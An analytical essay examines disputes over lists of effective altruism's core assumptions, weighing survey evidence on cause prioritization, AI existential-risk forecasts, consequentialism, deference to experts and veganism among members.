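If members lean towards AI as they get more involved, newcomers might reasonably want to hear about it at the start. An organiser of the effective altruism group in Bath argued this in 2025 in *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?* A member of the group who was interested in conservation and plant biology had been surprised to find that about half the organisations at a student conference in London worked on AI. The organiser admitted to mentioning climate change and pandemics before AI when talking to passing students, called the result a "bait and switch", and proposed that introductory courses include data on where the movement's money and attention go.

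The organiser cited Hartree and Mowshowitz in passing for describing ideological tendencies that most introductions leave out, such as a leaning towards consequentialism. That is a fair use of both lists, but Hartree's would hardly have prepared the student for the conference, since AI appears only as an example in one of its 21 items.

The organiser's most striking evidence was that 47% of highly engaged members gave top priority only to a longtermist cause, while 13% gave it only to a near-term one. The post attributes these figures to the 2024 survey, but they come from the 2022 survey. Elsey and Moss published its results in May 2024, which may explain the error. Among less engaged members, the split was 26% longtermist to 31% near-term.

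The organiser concluded that people shift towards longtermist causes as they become more involved. A single survey can't establish that. The organiser also writes that people with other interests often drift away, and if they do, the remaining members will be more longtermist even if nobody has changed their mind.

Several commenters objected to the premise that the movement had promised neutrality and failed to deliver it. Neutrality between causes, one of them wrote, means being open to any cause and then ranking them by scale, neglectedness and tractability. On that understanding, very unequal shares are what a neutral process should be expected to produce. (Another commenter thought the movement was no longer neutral in this sense either.)

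Others questioned the claim that most of the movement's money goes to longtermist causes. They pointed out that GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, moves about $200 million a year, and that a climate fund run by Founders Pledge had just received $50 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy was giving roughly $35 million a year to biosecurity.

The commenters are right about what neutrality means, but this doesn't really answer the complaint. A group that ranks causes by an impartial method should still tell newcomers the result early. Causes also matter to people deciding whether to join. In a follow-up survey of about 600 members, Elsey and Moss asked whether respondents would have got involved if the movement had not worked much on the causes that interested them most at the time. While 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have, 31.5% thought it more likely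 that they would not. The survey covered only people who did join, so it can't show how many others looked at the list of causes and left.

### The premises since 2022

When Hartree wrote that most people who had looked into it put the risk above 1%, a large forecasting tournament was under way on a similar question. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 1%. Hartree's claim therefore held clearly for the experts and was borderline for the superforecasters, although existential catastrophe is a wider category than extinction.

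Estimates for AI alone are also mostly above 1%, but they vary widely. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its surveys of AI researchers, the 2023 survey asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four differently worded questions. The median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered one of these questions gave a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put that question to 241 AI models, whose median was 10%, but suspects that the models largely repeat what people have published, including these surveys, which would make their agreement weak evidence about the risk.

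*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to work through the disagreement with 22 forecasters and experts. The concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, the example project would save 160,000 expected lives on the first figure and 960 on the second. On the sceptics' figure, the project would have to cost less than $4.8 million to beat the charity that saves a life for $5,000.

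The newest expert forecasts depend heavily on how fast AI improves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Experts attributed roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow case and about two-thirds in the rapid one.

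Such a disaster could leave more than 7 billion people alive, so these numbers don't directly confirm Hartree's. But they support his claim that new technologies account for much of the danger, and AI is much more prominent in them than its single mention in item 16 would suggest.

Some researchers at the leading companies give higher estimates in public. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sees at least a 10% chance that AI leads to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". Individual statements like this are a poor guide to the views of the field as a whole, because the people who make them are often the most worried.

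Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. This result is hard to use against Hartree's figure because it measures which concern comes first, not how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. A researcher can believe there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud that is happening now.

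It is more relevant to his claim that few people are trying to reduce the risk. Another 4% of the researchers named alignment and control, or keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human control. So these problems came first for only a small minority of the researchers who answered. Broader concern now seems common. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. But researchers who want a slowdown may not be working to reduce the risk themselves.

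How neglected AI safety looks also depends on whether one considers only effective altruism or the wider world. Within the movement, a cause that fills half the stalls at a conference is not neglected. But one commenter in the dispute over introductions observed that global health has many funders and organisations outside the movement, and guessed that a very large share of AI safety work still had ties to it.

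The difference matters because Hartree's "therefore" comes right after the claim that few people are working on these risks. The first researchers in a field can take the most promising projects, and each later arrival tends to remove a smaller share of the risk. If the number of people working on AI safety grows tenfold while the risk stays at 5%, the problem is as serious as before, but one more donation probably does less. Neglect alone is also a weak reason to prioritize a problem, since people may be avoiding it because nobody knows how to solve it. To choose between AI safety and malaria, a donor would still need an estimate of how much risk the next million dollars removes, which can't be obtained from forecasts of the risk alone.

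## How readers disputed the list, and whether it describes the movement

As of July 2026, Hartree's post had only nine comments, three of them his own, and the recorded disagreement comes from just five readers. No comment had more than 4 points, while the post had 91. That score shows that people liked the post, but not that they accepted all 21 items.

Two readers broadly endorsed the list. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and used to work there with Hartree, thought it was "certainly closer to what folks involved in EA actually think" than Mowshowitz's list was. LukasRos called it a great list and thought it matched most of the existing community, apart from "the few exceptions that get outsized attention".

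LukasRos also complained that items 8 and 11 now overlap, since Hartree had renamed them "Impartial altruism" and "Impartiality". The titles do overlap, but item 8 is advice about spending and item 11 is a claim about whose welfare matters, so a person can accept one and reject the other. LukasRos also objected that Hartree had crossed out item 19 without arguing whether veganism should be a value of the movement. Hartree's footnote doesn't settle that, because it only covers how members treat people who aren't vegan.

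Guy Raveh objected to item 15. He agreed that mainstream institutions have many problems, but thought people should still aspire to act through them. Hartree's wording doesn't rule this out, though he puts more weight on the opportunities that failing institutions leave for others. JimHenry pointed out that "Evangelicalism", the title of item 13, is a specific movement within Christianity, and Hartree changed it to "Evangelism" the next day.

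### What the list is a list of

Zach Stein-Perlman raised the more basic objection that lists like this are "necessarily imprecise" unless the writer specifies what they are lists of. He offered four possibilities, and Raveh added a fifth the next day.

| Reading | Who proposed it | What would show that an item belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary conditions for being an effective altruist | Stein-Perlman | Nobody who rejects it counts as one |
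| What the community broadly accepts | Stein-Perlman | Most members agree with it |
| Axioms underlying those beliefs | Stein-Perlman | The beliefs don't follow without it |
| Common perceptions of the community | Stein-Perlman | Many people think members believe it |
| Beliefs that people are frowned on for rejecting | Raveh | Members disapprove of those who reject it |

The choice matters because the same item can be true on one reading and false on another. Suppose 80 of a group's 100 members are utilitarians and the other 20 are Kantians who give to the same malaria charities. The group broadly accepts utilitarianism, but it isn't a condition of membership, and nobody frowns on the Kantians. It probably isn't an axiom behind the donations either, because the Kantians chose the same charities without it. Whether it is a common perception depends on what people think of the group, and they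 could be wrong.

One LessWrong reader of Mowshowitz's essay proposed that effective altruism has a further hidden assumption, that there is only one right morality. A poll of members wouldn't settle whether it does, since people can rely on an assumption they have never thought about or put into words.

Hartree replied that he had aimed to list what the community broadly accepts. He was mostly thinking of people who had been "fairly deeply involved for several years", and he was also idealising a bit according to his own tastes. Raveh would instead have listed the basic beliefs that a person would be "widely frowned upon" for rejecting, even if they rejected only one. Hartree didn't answer him. A belief could fit Hartree's list but not Raveh's, since a community can broadly accept a belief without disapproving of people who reject it.

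Several of Mowshowitz's points are already about penalties. His point 1 includes the attitude that alternatives to utilitarianism are mistakes, and points 18 and 19 are about whom members condemn. Hartree's versions of 1 and 18 are about what people should believe and how they should treat one another. So the two lists differ partly because they describe different things. Both could be right about those items, since members might agree that blame is usually unhelpful and still blame people.

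Hartree acknowledged that he had idealised the movement in places, but he didn't mark which items describe it and which describe his hopes for it. This makes his list harder to test. In item 18, for example, he writes that "we should" praise people who criticise the assumptions. If somebody showed that members shun their critics, he could answer that he was idealising there.

### Rival descriptions of the movement

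Gaensbauer (2022) gave nearly the opposite verdict on the original list in *It's Time to Fix How Effective Altruism Is Perceived*, published three days before Hartree's post. He thought that only a few of Mowshowitz's points, "if any", were false. He regarded Mowshowitz as a relative outsider who took part in neighbouring communities and understood effective altruism about as accurately as anyone ever had. The contest judge who found "only two errors" agreed but did not name them.

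But Gaensbauer also wrote that the list rests on how people perceive the movement, not necessarily on how it is, and that these perceptions are "both true and false". That is hard to reconcile with his finding almost nothing false, unless he meant that the points are more imprecise than wrong. He did complain of a lack of precision. He gave his verdict before arguing for it, as he planned to assess the points in later posts. He also warned that publishing a correction and doing nothing more, which is roughly what Hartree did, "has almost always failed".

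Three years later, the blogger Ozy Brennan, who posts as ozymandias, tried to describe the movement without recruiting for it or reforming it. In *Effective Altruism: An Unmanifesto* (ozymandias, 2025), Brennan argued that most definitions serve one of two purposes. Some are meant to persuade, so they make the movement look uncontroversial and bring in the rest of its worldview "through the back door". Others make claims that the writer would like to be true but that often aren't. By his own account, Hartree's list partly belongs to the second kind.

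Brennan complains that almost nobody disagrees with the persuasive definitions. No one chooses charities out of hostility to evidence, for example. Yet effective altruists do unusual things, which Brennan thinks is because they believe unusual things. Members can hide this from themselves through what the writer Michael Nielsen calls "EA judo", which means treating a criticism as another contribution to the debate about how to do the most good. Brennan admits to doing this occasionally but thinks it fails to take opponents seriously on their own terms. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the contest.

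So Brennan asked what effective altruists believe that other people tend not to, and listed four short beliefs, such as "Think with numbers", and nine longer ones. The first of the nine is "welfarist, maximizing consequentialism", the view that people should act to make everyone as well-off as possible. The second includes disregarding special relationships. Both are closer to Mowshowitz's points 1 and 11 than to Hartree's versions. The nine also cover subjects missing from both 2022 lists, including a liberal, technocratic approach to politics and a belief that the past was terrible and the future will be weird.

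Some of Hartree's edits do poorly on this test. He changes "Suffering is The Bad" to the claim that suffering is bad, all else equal, which is more accurate, but nearly everyone outside the movement accepts it too. They also accept doing what works and learning from feedback. His items on scope sensitivity, impartial giving and existential risk are still distinctive. But a reader who wants to know why effective altruists behave differently from other charitable people would learn more from Brennan's list than from Hartree's item 2.

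Brennan's list will overstate how uniform the movement is, since no effective altruist, Brennan included, believes all of it, according to the introduction on the *Effective Altruism Definitions Series* page. The list may also omit beliefs about the movement itself. Nuño Sempere commented that members also believe its institutions are a good means to its goals, its leaders are worth deferring to, and its community is worth recruiting people into. He argued that a definition without these beliefs might count Bill Gates as an effective altruist and would overlook the community's dysfunctions. Sempere had a personal reason to notice the omission, because he had gone through "a small crisis" when he came to believe that the Centre for Effective Altruism wasn't cost-effective.

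David Nash replied that people in effective altruism seem less likely to think such things than people in most other movements. Nash and Sempere could both be right, since members might trust their leaders more than outsiders do but less than members of a political party, for example, trust theirs. Nash also answered a stronger claim than Sempere had made, because he wrote of "blind deferral", while Sempere had said only that members think the leaders worth deferring to. Hartree and Mowshowitz both partly address this in items 12 to 14, on belief in the movement, growth and reputation.

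None of these writers counted how many people hold the beliefs. Another LessWrong reader of Mowshowitz's essay had wanted to know how many people hold each of his tenets themselves, and how many think each one is a key tenet of effective altruism. The two numbers could be far apart. Dullaghan (2019) reported in *EA Survey 2019 Series* that about 86% of that year's respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, but neither Hartree nor Mowshowitz lists atheism as a core assumption. Surveys of the movement offer some evidence on how many members hold a few of the contested beliefs, but not on which ones members consider central.

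### Moral theory

In the same 2019 survey, 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, especially the utilitarian kind. This supports the claim that the movement broadly accepts something like item 1. But respondents had to pick from four fixed answers, and when a reader asked for definitions, Dullaghan declined to say what respondents had meant. Such terms can be confusing. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay was puzzled that he rejected utilitarianism, because the reader had taken the word to mean only a consistent ranking of gambles over possible outcomes.

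The sample of 2,513 people was large but not random, and it leaned towards subscribers to the movement's own media. Dullaghan also included only people who accepted both the basic ideas and, however loosely, the description "Effective Altruist", so people who like the ideas but reject the label are missing.

In any case, the figure can't show whether Hartree or Mowshowitz is right, because there was no separate box for Hartree's "two-thirds utilitarianism." Someone who thinks utilitarianism is probably right but gives other theories serious weight would tick the same box as someone who thinks the alternatives are mistakes.

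A much smaller survey did offer something like it. In *What do staff at CEA believe?*, Lizka Vaintrob (2023) reported the answers of 31 people, out of about 40, at a Centre for Effective Altruism staff retreat in April 2023. Thirty answered a question about morality, choosing up to two descriptions each. Ten chose "I'm very consequentialist". Thirteen said they lean consequentialist for decisions such as what their project should work on, but have "a more mundane approach to daily life". That answer and "Big fan of moral uncertainty" were the two most popular.

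Those two answers are very close to Hartree's item 1, in which he cites moral uncertainty and advises against thinking in utilitarian terms most of the time. The result also fits the 2019 figure, because a person who calculates at work but not at home could have picked consequentialism from a list of four theories. The sample is tiny and comes from a single organisation, and Vaintrob regretted how she had set up many of the questions. But the respondents were deeply involved people of the sort Hartree had in mind, and only a third of them called themselves very consequentialist.

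The movement also has members who reject consequentialism altogether, so accepting it is not a condition of membership. One of the criticism contest's judges was a non-consequentialist and called this a minority viewpoint within effective altruism.

Psychologists have since compared effective altruists with other people on the same questions, which is closer to Brennan's test of distinctiveness. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025), Law, Syropoulos and colleagues studied 119 self-identified effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the general public with similar demographics. One of their questionnaires splits utilitarian attitudes into impartial beneficence, which means promoting the greatest benefit regardless of who receives it, and instrumental harm, which means accepting harm to a few people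 for the good of many.

Effective altruists scored highest on both. On instrumental harm, their average was 0.96 standard deviations above the general public's and 1.18 above the organ donors'. If effective altruists' and the public's scores follow bell curves of the same width, the average effective altruist is more accepting of instrumental harm than about 83% of the public. Law and colleagues note that instrumental harm is rejected in the movement's foundational texts.

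This counts somewhat against the gentler parts of Hartree's item 1, in which deontology and common-sense ethics often guide daily life. But the questionnaire asked about principles rather than conduct, and Law and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have been signalling a consequentialist identity they wouldn't act on. In the same study, effective altruists who endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly didn't report giving more money or volunteering more time, and they were no more likely to pick the higher-impact cause in a task with a small real donation at stake.

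Effective altruists also expressed less moral concern for friends and family than either of the other groups did, and more concern than the public did for outsiders, stigmatised people and even villains. This is compatible with Hartree's item 11 and doesn't establish Mowshowitz's claim that members think they shouldn't value family above others, because it compares levels of concern between groups. A woman can care slightly less about her brother than her neighbour cares about his, and still care far more about her brother than about a stranger.

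The sample has its own weaknesses. Law and colleagues recruited through the EA Forum, a Giving What We Can Slack channel and the Twitter account of the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, so they probably reached committed members and Singer's admirers. They also dropped 87 of the 206 people who finished the survey, because they had failed attention checks or had duplicate IP addresses.

### Deference to experts

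In late 2022, respondents to the EA Survey rated the statement that the community "should defer to mainstream experts on most topics, rather than embrace contrarian views". Elsey and Moss report that 23% agreed and 46% disagreed, leaving 31% in the middle. Highly engaged respondents were less inclined to defer.

This is fairly good evidence against Mowshowitz's claim in point 15 that effective altruists often trust the consensus. It fits Hartree's item 15 better, especially among the long-involved people he was describing, but only loosely. The statement respondents rated contrasts deference with contrarianism, whereas Hartree recommends starting with the experts and then checking for what they miss. Someone who does both might disagree with the statement or choose the middle answer. Respondents also didn't rate the other half of Mowshowitz's point, that members can safely ignore topics that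 already get attention.

Ballan reports that agreement with the movement's ideas had changed little by 2024, and that people more willing to defer to mainstream experts gave AI risks a lower priority. Items 15 and 16 may therefore be connected in members' minds, because a person who trusts established institutions has less reason to think those institutions have overlooked a catastrophe.

As Sempere pointed out, members who distrust mainstream experts may still defer to one another. In Vaintrob's staff survey, 17 of 31 people said they combined deferring with working out their own cause priorities, and two just deferred to the organisation or its stakeholders. Seventeen also wanted to learn more about AI so they could form their own views or defer less. Staff therefore deferred a good deal, though hardly blindly. The survey can't confirm Nash's comparison, because nobody put the same questions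 to staff in another movement.

Vaintrob also asked whether a random group of colleagues would stigmatise people for their opinions on cause priorities, which is close to Raveh's question about frowning. Most respondents thought not, but seven gave answers above neutral, which worried her a little. This gives Raveh's reading some support even inside a central organisation, but only on cause priorities and only from a minority. The survey didn't ask about the 21 assumptions, and people's fear of stigma doesn't prove that it happens.

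### Veganism

In 2019, 46% of EA Survey respondents were vegan or vegetarian and 48% ate meat, though most of those who did were trying to cut down. The shares had barely changed by 2024, when 25.5% were vegan and 20.3% vegetarian. Vegans are far more common among respondents than in the general population, but about three-quarters of respondents aren't vegan. If members generally treated non-vegans as unserious, they would be dismissing most of the movement.

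However, Mowshowitz wrote only that "many" members do this, and a quarter of the movement is many people. Diet figures also can't show how vegans behave towards everyone else, and the only evidence on that is conflicting anecdotes. Hartree and the people he asked didn't recognise the description. But besides the reader who had met pressure from a small fraction of members, another commented briefly under Mowshowitz's essay that it had happened to them.

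In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who had been vegan for ten years argued that the movement had long overemphasised diet. The judge asked whether the movement had lost good people by hectoring them about meat, and answered "No idea". The judge had little reason to exaggerate the problem, though these remarks aren't evidence that members think meat-eaters are evil.

"Wildly off" was probably too strong, then, since some people did face the pressure Mowshowitz described. Nobody knows whether "many" is accurate, and finding out would require asking members who eat meat, in several countries, how others in the movement treat them.
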